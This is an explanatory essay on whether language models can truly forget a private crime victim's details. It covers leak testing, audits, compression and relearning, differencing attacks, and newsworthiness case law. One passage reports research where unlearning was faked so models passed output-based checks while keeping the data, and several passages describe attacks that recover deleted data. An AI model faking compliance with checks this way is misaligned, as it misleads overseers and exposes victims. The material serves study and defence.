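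Asking a question once is not enough either. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a fact may appear in one answer out of fifty. Most benchmarks test only the model's most probable answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance that at least one of several answers reveals the forgotten fact. The table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, tested on the TOFU benchmark's invented authors. RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly adds the model's most revealing answers to the forget set.

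| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The researchers call the forgetting achieved by current methods an illusion, but the second row weakens that conclusion. The retrained model never saw the facts in question, so its score of 0.622 must come from lucky guesses or generous scoring. Only the part of NPO's score above that level, about 0.12, suggests memory. RULE, by contrast, avoids the true answer far more consistently than a model that had never seen the facts would. That protects a private person, but a patient tester might infer that someone had removed information. RULE also did less well on news articles, where the most revealing of its 16 answers scored 0.50, compared with 0.77 for NPO.

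However many answers come back clean, some risk remains. Suppose the company collects 1,000 answers to questions about Anna Lind and none of them leaks anything. If the true leak rate is p, the probability of 1,000 clean answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most roughly 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 leaks in a million questions. For n clean answers, the limit is

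p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To promise at most one leak in a million questions, the company would need about three million clean answers.

Few people will ask about Anna Lind, which makes the limit less alarming. If 100 people a year asked about her, a rate of 0.3% would mean about one leak every three years. But a stalker could ask 1,000 times, and at that rate he would have a 95% chance of seeing her street at least once. He might not recognize it if the other answers named other streets. These estimates assume that users ask the kinds of questions the company tested, using the same model and settings.

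Membership inference can check for deletion using the probabilities a model assigns to a passage instead of the model's answers. Because it tests specific passages, it misses facts that the model can state in other words. It can also reveal unlearning that went too far, because the model then assigns the forgotten passage a lower probability than text it never saw.

The most meaningful test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without her data, since unlearning is defined as matching that retrained model. But a developer that retrains for the test could release the retrained model instead. Researchers therefore make the comparison on small models and use it to judge a method, not a particular deletion. They also need several retrained models, because training runs on the same data give somewhat different results.

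A regulator could likewise audit the method. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a strict standard in which no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with the unlearned model as with a retrained one, or the reverse. An ε of 0 means nobody can tell the two apart. The auditor trains a model with a random half of some candidate batches, unlearns that half, and tries to guess from the finished model which batches were included. The more often the guesses are right over repeated runs, the higher ε must be.

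Methods with mathematical guarantees had very small values. Common methods without them, including gradient ascent, often exceeded 50, which would permit an outcome to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely and so guarantees nothing. The tests used small image and text datasets, and the repeated training would be very expensive for a commercial model. A low value shows only that this audit failed to refute the guarantee.

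An inspector who sees only a product's answers can verify much less. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked unlearning in a way that passed output-based checks about 97% of the time while leaving the model's internal representations unchanged. They propose comparing those representations instead.

### When forgotten text comes back

A model can pass every test on the day of the deletion and fail later. One cause is compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In simple schemes, the software rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

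Δ = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 0.8 and N is 4, Δ is 0.1. A weight of 0.52 that unlearning has lowered to 0.49 becomes 0.5 either way, so the rounding wipes out the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how compression affects unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. Models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit compression. The researchers attribute this to the small changes these methods make to the model. They propose larger changes to the parts most involved in the forgotten data, but found the results unstable.

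Methods from 2026 resist compression better. Forgetting with *KUDA* (2026) mostly survived 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the 4-bit models lost some usefulness. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that its method stayed close to full-precision performance at 4 bits on the MUSE news articles after changing only about 0.1% of the weights. These results matter most for published models, which people often compress to run on their own computers.

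Further training is the other cause. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to research abstracts and computer code in a model with 6 billion weights. With one common method, accuracy on that material fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One brief round of training on the same material brought it back to about 77%. Anyone who retrains a model this way already has the text, so the experiment alone shows little danger to Anna Lind.

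The results in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) are worrying for victims. Deeb and Roger took unlearned models, retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the information must still have been in the weights. The models had learned those facts in their original training. Deeb and Roger warn that tests that teach a model the material shortly before unlearning, as TOFU and MUSE do, may make the forgetting look more robust than it is.

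Further training can restore unlearned information even when nobody intends it to. *BLUR* (2025) found that training on harmless data can partly reverse unlearning, especially when the new data overlaps with what the model lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with the same form but about different people or things can bring forgotten facts back, while text about the same subjects in a different form did not. If that holds for news, a routine update with reports of other murders could restore what the model had lost about the Lind case. However, Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that further training seemed unable to reverse, so recovery may not be inevitable.

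### Checking requires the details

A tester has to know Anna Lind's street to check whether a model still gives it, and the company has to keep the street on file to repeat the test after each update. A person who asks a company to forget her address may therefore leave it with a copy of that address, in a file that also records who she is and why she wrote. If she does the testing herself, she has to type the details into a product whose operator may store the conversation.

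Output filters need the same information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an older Facebook scheme that asked people to upload their own intimate images so the company could recognize and remove copies. Storing the street name as a hash would help only a little, since anyone who obtained the hash could try every street name in the country. A cryptographic proof like the one *zkUnlearner* proposes could at least let the company avoid showing her data to an outside checker.

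The most direct attempt to give people evidence of deletion makes the problem plain. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, have the company calculate a gap for each text:

G = mean[log p₀ − log p₁]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give each token, and the mean is over the tokens. The gap is large when unlearning has made the text much less probable. As evidence that the deletion worked, the company can present a large gap on the text it was asked to delete and a small gap on other text. None of eleven existing methods provided such evidence while also forgetting thoroughly, keeping good general ability and hiding what had been deleted.

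Their remedy first trains the weaker methods further until the gap on the requested text is wide. The product then drafts its answers with the *original* model and discards any draft with too large a gap. This improved most scores on TOFU and MUSE. But to serve answers that don't mention Anna Lind, the company has to keep running the original model, which has memorized text about her. The evidence would show her that, by the company's own calculation, the product suppresses certain sentences, which is less than most people mean by deletion.

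### Comparing two versions

Comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal who requested deletion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, trained a program to compare a model's outputs before and after one person's record was removed. On one simple classifier, ordinary membership inference scored near 0.5, no better than chance, while the comparison scored 0.89. Full retraining does not prevent this. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) reports a score of 0.89 for models retrained after 1% of the data was removed.

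Both experiments used models much simpler than chatbots, but language models have the same weakness. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that someone who can query both the original and unlearned versions of a language model can extract significantly more deleted data than from the original alone, even after exact unlearning. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that privacy also got worse for many people whose data stayed in the model.

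A deletion request can itself reveal sensitive information about a victim. If last month's model identified Anna Lind as a murdered man's widow and this month's model returns nothing about her, a hostile stranger who compares the two can infer that the old answer was probably true and that it matters to Lind.

Withdrawing the old version helps prevent outsiders from comparing it with the new one. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that compliance will normally require the company to do this at once. That works for a closed product unless someone saved the earlier answers, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Removing several people's data together also makes the comparison less revealing. In the Hessian-free experiments, it did no better than chance once more than 5% of the data had been removed. No batch of erasure requests would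 approach 5% of a web corpus, but those experiments used a simple classifier, which is a poor guide to how large a batch a language model would need.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals: removal, which means that the data had no influence on the weights, and suppression, which means that the product doesn't output certain things. Each can succeed without the other. A filter can block a phone number without removing its influence on the weights, and a model retrained without the number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

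In their view, three further mismatches follow. A model can infer a private fact about someone from information about similar people and from details in the user's question. Harmless answers can be used for harmful purposes. Either kind of unlearning can also unintentionally change other answers.

The phone-number example is weaker for private victims. A model retrained without the thread could still name Anna Lind's street, but only as one guess among thousands, and a user would have no reason to believe it. The critique is strongest for things that appear in many places. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator that could draw something like Mickey Mouse even though the only images of him in its training data were people's own photographs. Anna Lind, by contrast, appears on 16 pages, which a developer could find.

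Their point about boundaries does apply to her. They ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photographs or photographs with the person in the background. An article about the murder that mentions only "the victim's wife" raises the same question, and testing cannot settle it.

They also predicted that unlearning techniques were unlikely to improve much soon. Some later papers make that forecast look too pessimistic, though none is a direct reply. RULE nearly eliminated leaks about invented authors, unlearning by newer methods survives compression, and the methods with guarantees passed the 2026 audit, which Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the critique, helped write. But most of this progress is in suppression, which nobody has shown to be the same goal as deletion, and the audited methods have not yet been shown to work on large language models.

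The critique's practical advice is to judge companies by reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. This has a drawback for victims, because a company that tried hard might escape a large fine even if its model revealed a victim's street. But if the law demanded perfect deletion and nobody could check it, the company that made the boldest claims would look the most compliant.

### What a deletion notice could say

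An honest notice would depend on what the company had done.

| What the company did | What it can tell Anna Lind |
|---|---|
| Retrained without the 16 pages | These pages played no part in training this model. Other pages may contain the same facts, and the model may still guess |
| Adjusted the existing weights | The model stopped giving the listed facts in our tests. Someone may still be able to recover them |
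| Added an output filter | The product blocks the listed facts. The weights have not changed, and we keep the facts in order to block them |
| Left the pages out of future training data | Later models will not train on these pages or on the copies we found. The current model has not changed |

If the company adjusted the weights, it should describe the tests with numbers. It might write: "We collected 1,000 answers to 50 questions about you, and none contained your street. For questions like these, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.3%." It should name the model version, state whether the tests covered compressed copies, and give the date the old version went offline. It should also warn her that web search may still find the thread and that the company cannot change copies of the model that others have downloaded.

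A notice certifying deletion would be out of date after the next round of training. A promise to repeat the tests on every new version would therefore be more useful to the victim, but the company could repeat them only if she let it keep a record of her street.

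## Newsworthiness: the arguments over what a model should keep

A developer that could remove Anna Lind completely from a model would still have to decide whether it should. The usual reason to refuse is newsworthiness. European law lets a company cite it against an erasure request, and California's exemption for matters of public concern also protects it. No court seems to have ruled on how newsworthiness applies to what a model has memorized, but judges have argued for fifty years about when the press may name victims and what victims' relatives can object to.

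### Names from public records

In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state can't punish the accurate publication of a name from court records that are open to the public. A television reporter in Georgia had read a dead rape victim's name in the indictments, which anyone could inspect, and broadcast it. Georgia made it a misdemeanor to broadcast a rape victim's name, and her father sued for invasion of privacy but lost. The Court reasoned that crimes and trials are the public's business, and that the interest in privacy fades once a fact is on the public record.

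Fourteen years later, in *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989), the Court protected a newspaper that had printed a name the police should have withheld. A woman in Florida reported a robbery and rape, and the sheriff's department left a report with her full name in its pressroom. A trainee at a local weekly copied it, and the paper printed her name, violating state law and its own policy. She testified that her mother had received threatening phone calls, and that she herself had moved and asked for police protection. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the Court overturned the award by six votes to three.

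The majority applied a test from an earlier case. If a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish it for publishing only to serve an interest of the highest order. The judges accepted that victims' privacy, their safety and their willingness to report crimes were highly significant interests. But they thought the police could have protected the woman by leaving her name out of the report. They also objected that the law made newspapers liable automatically, and that it applied to mass media but not to a person who told fifty others.

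The majority found the article newsworthy, "as opposed to the specific identity contained within it". The Court protected the newspaper's choice to print the victim's name but treated the crime as the matter of public concern, which is some support for separating the two.

Justice Byron White, who had written the *Cox* opinion, dissented. In his view, *Cox* stopped states from relying on the press to keep secrets they had made no effort to keep themselves, but Florida had made an effort. He also objected that the majority had taken its test from a case about naming a teenage murder suspect, when a victim has a stronger claim to privacy than a suspect.

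These rulings limit what an American state may punish but don't oblige anyone to publish or keep a name, so a developer is free to leave Anna Lind out of its model. They are a bigger obstacle for a victim who wants a court to order a developer to leave a name out. In the Epstein survivors' suit, Google and xAI could cite *Florida Star*, because the Justice Department itself released the survivors' details. The survivors have a fairly good reply. The Court stressed that a government release gives a newspaper reason to think publication is lawful, and a company would have trouble relying on that reason once the government has withdrawn the pages and the victims have asked it to stop.

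### Scattered facts and compiled ones

In the same year as *Florida Star*, the U.S. Supreme Court was more protective of old public facts in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the rap sheet, a summary of arrests, charges and convictions, of a businessman whose company had defence contracts. Every entry had once been public somewhere, but the Court ruled that the FBI could refuse. It saw a "vast difference" between records found by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The government called the obscurity of such scattered records practical obscurity.

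In 2009, a stranger who wanted to know about Anna Lind would have needed the right newspapers and the forum thread. A language model that had memorized all 16 pages could combine them in one answer, and so could a search product. The European judges who created the delisting right had much the same worry about search engines.

The comparison is limited because the Court was interpreting the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which governs what federal agencies must disclose, and it noted that the constitutional question is different. The records also concerned the man as a suspect, not a victim. Still, the reasoning about names carries over quite well. The judges discussed an earlier case in which law students had asked for summaries of disciplinary hearings at the Air Force Academy. The students could learn how the academy enforced its honour code without knowing which cadets it had punished.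 The judges added that a reader can often identify somebody from the remaining details even after the names are removed.

### Relatives and the dead

The FBI released the rap sheets of the businessman's brothers after they died, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a party to the case. If privacy ends at death, a murder victim has none, but surviving relatives can have a privacy interest of their own. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously recognized that interest in *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004). A lawyer had requested photographs of a White House official's body because he doubted that the death was a suicide, although five investigations had concluded that it was. The relatives were protecting their own peace of mind, which does not depend on the dead man's reputation.

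The lawyer then had to produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe that officials might have acted improperly, and he had none. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the decision painful for reporters, who often need to see a record before they can know whether it is evidence of anything. The objection is serious for crime reporting, because police misconduct in a murder case usually comes to light when somebody outside the police keeps looking at the file.

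European judges have reached a similar result for the press itself. A Swedish paper could describe the Lind trial in detail, but a photograph of the body would be judged differently. *Société de Conception de Presse et d'Édition v. France* (2016) concerned a magazine that printed a picture of a man in captivity, taken by his torturers, as their trial opened. He had died of his injuries. French courts ordered the publisher to black out the picture in every copy on sale and to pay his mother €20,000 and each of his sisters €10,000. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld these orders. It accepted that the article contributed to a debate of general interest, and it gave weight to the fact that the blackout left the text and the other photographs untouched.

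In an earlier French case about a magazine's photograph of a murdered official, the court had also held that the relatives' grief called for caution, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Both cases concerned pictures of a dead or dying man, so they give Anna Lind a much stronger argument against a model that describes her husband's injuries than against one that mentions only that he was murdered. Data protection law gives her little help against such descriptions.

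Brazil's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about retelling the murder itself. Almost fifty years after a young woman's murder in 1958, the broadcaster Globo retold the story on television, with her name and images that the family had not authorized. Her brothers sued for what they called the right to forget the tragedy. In February 2021 the court rejected their claim by nine votes to one, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Nelson Curi et al c. Globo Comunicação e Participações S/A* (2022). The judges held that nobody can stop the publication of true and lawfully obtained facts merely because time has passed. They left courts free to deal with abuses case by case, on grounds such as honour, image and privacy.

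Belli, in *The right to be forgotten is not compatible with the Brazilian Constitution*, argues that the judges rejected one version of the right and left room for another, such as delisting by search engines. He also finds the result understandable in a region where dictatorships hid their crimes and the need to remember is strong. But in his account, a lower court ruled in 2013 for a man cleared of a massacre in his case against the same television programme, while the murdered woman's brothers lost in the same court. The judges reasoned in her case that the event could not be told without naming her. On this reasoning, a victim has a weaker claim than a wrongly suspected man, because the victim's name is more closely tied to the crime.

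### Reasons to keep the record

Newspapers' main argument against removal is that an archive should record what the paper printed. The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, tells people who want their names removed to ask search engines for delisting, because its ombudsman believes society needs a complete archive. USA TODAY Co.'s *Content removal request* is stricter, and says its papers neither remove nor de-index accurate stories, though they may add a note about later events. Such a note can help someone who was wrongly accused, but it does not help Anna Lind, because the stories about her were accurate from the start.

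The argument is weaker for a language model, because a model is a poor archive. It reproduces some articles, blends others and invents details, and nobody can cite it as the record of what a paper printed. If a developer removes Anna Lind from its model, all 15 articles remain where they were, and a historian can still read her testimony. The loss would be larger if people stopped consulting newspapers and took a chatbot's account as complete, and a developer should probably give that possibility some weight.

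Accountability is a better reason to keep crimes in a model. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Into Oblivion* (2021) describes a 2020 Minneapolis police statement about a man's death that mentioned apparent medical distress but left out that an officer had knelt on his neck. Video footage exposed the omission. A model that lost the event would lose the evidence against the police. People also came to call the event by the man's name, so removing the name would make the history almost impossible to follow.

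Offenders also benefit when a model forgets a crime. If the developer put the full text of the 15 articles into the forget set, the man who murdered Anna Lind's husband would benefit from her request as much as she would.

Some families want the dead remembered, but published accounts of what families ask for are scarce. Folkenflik (2021), in *Newsrooms Revisit Past Coverage As Editors Offer A Fresh Start*, reports on relatives who wanted a young man who had died to be remembered well, which an old story about his arrest made harder. The editor removed his name from the story but left it up. The case shows that a family can want someone remembered and also want information about him removed. It doesn't show what a murder victim's family would want, and two relatives of the same victim may want opposite things. Some victims want disclosure, as did the Epstein survivors who campaigned for the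 release of the files.

The last argument is about people who abuse removal tools. In June 2025 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit, found that one of its articles had disappeared from Google. The article described attempts to suppress the journalist Jack Poulson's reporting on a technology executive whom police had arrested on suspicion of domestic violence. Prosecutors never charged the executive, the woman withdrew her account, and a court sealed the arrest report.

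Somebody had exploited a tool that lets anyone report a dead web page. They submitted the article's address with some of its letters capitalized differently. That address led nowhere, and Google's software also removed the working page. Whenever the article returned, another request followed, for a total of nine between 7 May and 23 June. The same trick was used 21 times on two of Poulson's articles. Google confirmed the abuse and fixed the fault. It keeps no record of who uses the tool, so nobody knows who was responsible. The executive did not answer the foundation's questions.

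The foundation could notice that the article was missing from Google because it knew the article should have been there and could compare Google with other search engines. It could also get the article restored. Neither would be easy with unlearning, because a journalist can't tell whether information about an arrest was removed from a model or never learned, and restoring it would mean training the model again.

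Even good-faith removals can be hard to challenge. Cox (2026), in *After Google Europe Delisting Notice*, reports that the notice his small news site received did not identify the requester, the pages or the reason. He had to run searches from Ireland and compare the results to guess which pages had been delisted. Hiding the requester's identity is right for a murdered man's widow but much less so for a politician. A company could reduce the problem by publishing how many requests it grants and on what grounds, sorted by the requester's role in the story, without identifying anyone.

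### Reasons to forget the person

Private victims did not agree to become known, which is important but can't by itself settle what a model should keep. The accused did not agree either, and crime reporting would be impossible if everyone in a story had to consent. The lack of consent matters most for details that benefit the public least, such as Anna Lind's street.

The threats against the woman in *Florida Star* came after a paper with a circulation of about 18,000 printed one paragraph. Victims can be harassed even when their cases are not famous, and a chatbot reaches far more people than that paper did. The Court also took seriously the concern that victims who fear exposure will not go to the police. It is unclear whether a chatbot adds much to that fear, since a person deciding whether to report a rape may think first of the local press and the neighbours.

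Contextual integrity, the principle that Carlini and colleagues applied to GPT-2's output, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting, which cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. As a witness, Anna Lind had to answer questions, and she told the court that she had waited up for her husband until two. A reporter passed this on to readers who were following the trial, which the norms of court reporting allow. If a chatbot tells the same thing to a landlord who has typed in her name, the sender, the receiver and the terms are all different.

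Nissenbaum's theory allows information to flow in a new way if the new flow serves the purposes of the original setting as well as the old one did. It can therefore answer a critic who objects that history always moves information into new settings, and that someone reading the testimony in 2050 will also be outside the courtroom. Courts sit in public so that people can see whether the police and judges do their jobs. An account of how the Lind trial led the police to change serves that purpose, but a landlord's background check does not. But nobody has settled what the norms of a chatbot are, and the company that runs one has an interest in the answer.

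Public interest in a crime and in the people it happened to can fade at different speeds. Muchna's *Gazette content removal policy* quotes The Gazette in Iowa telling readers that a story's newsworthiness changes over time. The Lind case is still worth explaining if police officers still follow the rules that came out of it, but few people have needed the widow's name since the verdict.

Courts have treated time less consistently. In *Cox*, publicity weakened the victim's privacy, while in *Reporters Committee*, long obscurity restored some privacy to information that had once been public. The lower court in Brazil thought that fifty years had eased the brothers' pain, and counted this against their claim. The European judges did not count the years since the murder in the French magazine's favor, because the relatives were about to face the killers in court. Time seems to be a poor measure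 of how much a family suffers but a better measure of how much the public needs to know, so a developer would do well to use it only to judge public need.

### How newsrooms handle old names

Several American newsrooms already make it harder to connect people to old crime stories, though mostly for people the police once accused. BirminghamWatch's *Newsrooms Decide Some Personal Shames Shouldn't Last Forever* (2025) explains that editors may leave an article online and remove only the name and photograph, or hide the page from search engines. By September 2021 the *Boston Globe* had reviewed about 75 requests for such changes and acted on about half. Before it started reviewing requests, the paper consulted groups that work on victims' rights and criminal justice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Papers rethink past crime reporting*.

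Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* and its website, which started taking removal requests in 2018, refuse those about violence. This makes sense for offenders, because the public has more reason to know about a murderer than about someone who stole scrap metal. But a victim has more to gain from removal the worse the crime was, and a rule based only on seriousness would reject Anna Lind's request for the same reason it rejects the murderer's. The Gazette avoids part of this problem with a separate route for named victims. A developer that copied newsroom rules without such a route would have the same problem.

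European courts can also order a newspaper to remove a name while keeping the story online. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order that the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* replace a driver's name with the letter X in its online archive. The driver had caused a crash that killed two people, served his sentence and had his record cleared. The court's Grand Chamber confirmed the ruling in 2023. It is hard to see why the widow of a murdered man should have a weaker case for anonymity than the driver did.

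Deborah Dwyer, a researcher in North Carolina, asked 1,350 American adults how they would feel about a news organization that removed information from its archive. About 29% felt positive, 33% negative and 37% neutral. Two-thirds thought the public's right to know should come before reducing harm to individuals, yet most wanted to be able to have their own information taken down while still reading about others. The survey concerned newspapers and all kinds of stories, so the results may be a poor guide to attitudes toward murder victims' relatives, with whom most people would probably sympathize.

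### Keeping the event and dropping the name

Under a rule like the newsroom compromise, a model would keep what happened, who was responsible and what changed afterwards, but would not connect any of it with a private victim's name.

British newspapers have long reported sexual offences without naming the victim. The rules, which the press regulator IPSO explains to editors, keep the victim anonymous, while the defendant is normally named. So the Brazilian court's claim that nobody can tell such a story without the victim's name is too strong in general. It is more convincing when a case has been famous under that name for decades.

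A rule against naming people in cases of alleged sexual assault is harder to keep when the name is published before the allegation. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* has such a rule, but its *Fixing Oversights on Viral News* says the way news unfolds can lead the newspaper to name someone inadvertently, as with a missing teenager. An appeal for a missing person has to give the name, which may be on thousands of pages by the time an allegation appears.

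The rule works well for Anna Lind. Nobody needs her name to understand why the police changed their practice, just as nobody needed the cadets' names to understand the honour code. Her husband's name has to stay because people know the case by it, but the developer could remove her name and the street. People who knew the couple could still work out who the widow is, but most of them already know. The rule would still stop the landlord from starting with her name and finding the case.

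Removing a survivor's name can harm her if she has chosen to speak publicly. Suppose a woman writes a book about the man who assaulted her and campaigns for a change in the law. A chatbot that described the campaign without naming her would deny her credit for her work and leave the offender as the only person named. The *Florida Star* majority listed a victim who calls public attention to the offence as one whose name the law should not protect automatically. But publishing some facts about herself doesn't make the woman's address or medical records newsworthy, and she may one day want to stop being a campaigner.

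A person's choice to go public can also expose other people. If a murdered child's mother campaigns under her own name while the father wants to be left alone, anyone who knows her name can find his. A developer can't satisfy both parents completely. Its model could name the mother when discussing her public statements and leave the father out, but a curious user will still work out who he is.

The rule is least satisfactory when people dispute whether a crime happened. Indiana University Media School's *One newspaper debates when and why* recounts a newsroom argument over whether to name a woman after a grand jury's decision went against her accusation. The reporter argued that a legal decision did not change what the woman felt had happened to her, and refused to put her byline on the story if it used the name. The city editor first leaned toward naming the woman but came to agree with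 the reporter, partly because the evidence in such cases is often open to interpretation. The *Florida Star* majority, by contrast, thought a name might become a proper subject of public concern if people questioned whether the victim had made up an assault by a particular person.

Removing the accuser's name from a model while keeping the accused man's treats the accusation as proved. Keeping both names may expose a victim whose case was merely hard to prove. Removing both is often the fairest choice for two private people, but it would be wrong in a case like that of the technology executive, whose company held military contracts. His arrest was a fair subject for a reporter, and the woman's identity added nothing to the story. It therefore seems better to decide separately for each person, based on their public role.

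As BirminghamWatch points out, news organizations often report an arrest and never report how the case ended. A model trained on such coverage may contain the accusation but not the acquittal. Before deciding whom to name in a disputed case, a developer would need to find out the outcome, which may be missing from the training data.

### Who is asking

The public interest in telling the same facts depends on who asks for them. Four people might ask a chatbot what happened to Anna Lind: a student writing about police reform, a landlord, the man who murdered her husband and is now out of prison, and Lind herself. The public interest in answering is considerable for the student, small for the landlord and negative for the murderer, who could use the answer to find her. Lind has the strongest claim to know what the model holds about her.

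The American Freedom of Information Act deliberately makes no distinction between requesters. Under *Reporters Committee*, a journalist has the same right to a record as a neighbour or an employer. In *Favish*, the government told the Supreme Court that murderers and rapists often request photographs and autopsies of their own victims, and that the agency might have to hand them over if the relatives had no privacy interest. The agency also could not give the pictures to one trustworthy requester on condition that he kept them private, because the act has no way to restrict what happens after disclosure. The Court therefore required anyone who wanted such records to show a significant public interest first.

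Facts in a model's weights are like a released record, because every user gets answers from the same weights. An engineer can choose which facts to remove but can't remove them only for some users, so an unlearned fact is gone for the student and Anna Lind as well as for the murderer. Refusal training works like an output rule, because the model still holds the fact.

An output rule can take the conversation into account. If the user asks why the police changed their practice, the product can explain the case and mention a widow without naming her. If the user starts with her name, it can say it has no information about her. If the user asks where she lives now, it can refuse to answer, regardless of the user's reason. The product could also give Anna Lind a fuller answer once she proved who she was.

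A chatbot can't do this reliably, though, because it rarely knows who is typing, and a murderer can claim to be a student. Asking people for proof would create new records of who looked up which victim. It would also make the company decide who counts as a journalist, and the press would have good reason to distrust that power. In practice the rule has to depend more on the question than on the person asking. That is still useful because the landlord and the student usually ask different things, though a determined liar will sometimes get through.

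A developer could divide the material by how much its newsworthiness varies. Nobody has a good public reason to learn from a chatbot the street where a murder victim's widow lives, so the developer loses nothing by removing it from the weights, if it can. But a local historian or a relative may have a good reason to ask about the connection between her name and the murder. A rule restricting the model's outputs suits that information better, because the developer can change the rule if she decides to speak publicly or if new evidence reopens the case.

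If the developer publishes the weights, an output rule no longer helps. The developer has to make one decision for everyone who will ever ask, and the student's interest in the widow's name is too slight to justify giving it to the murderer. The developer should therefore leave her name and street out of the training data and keep the trial and the police reform in.
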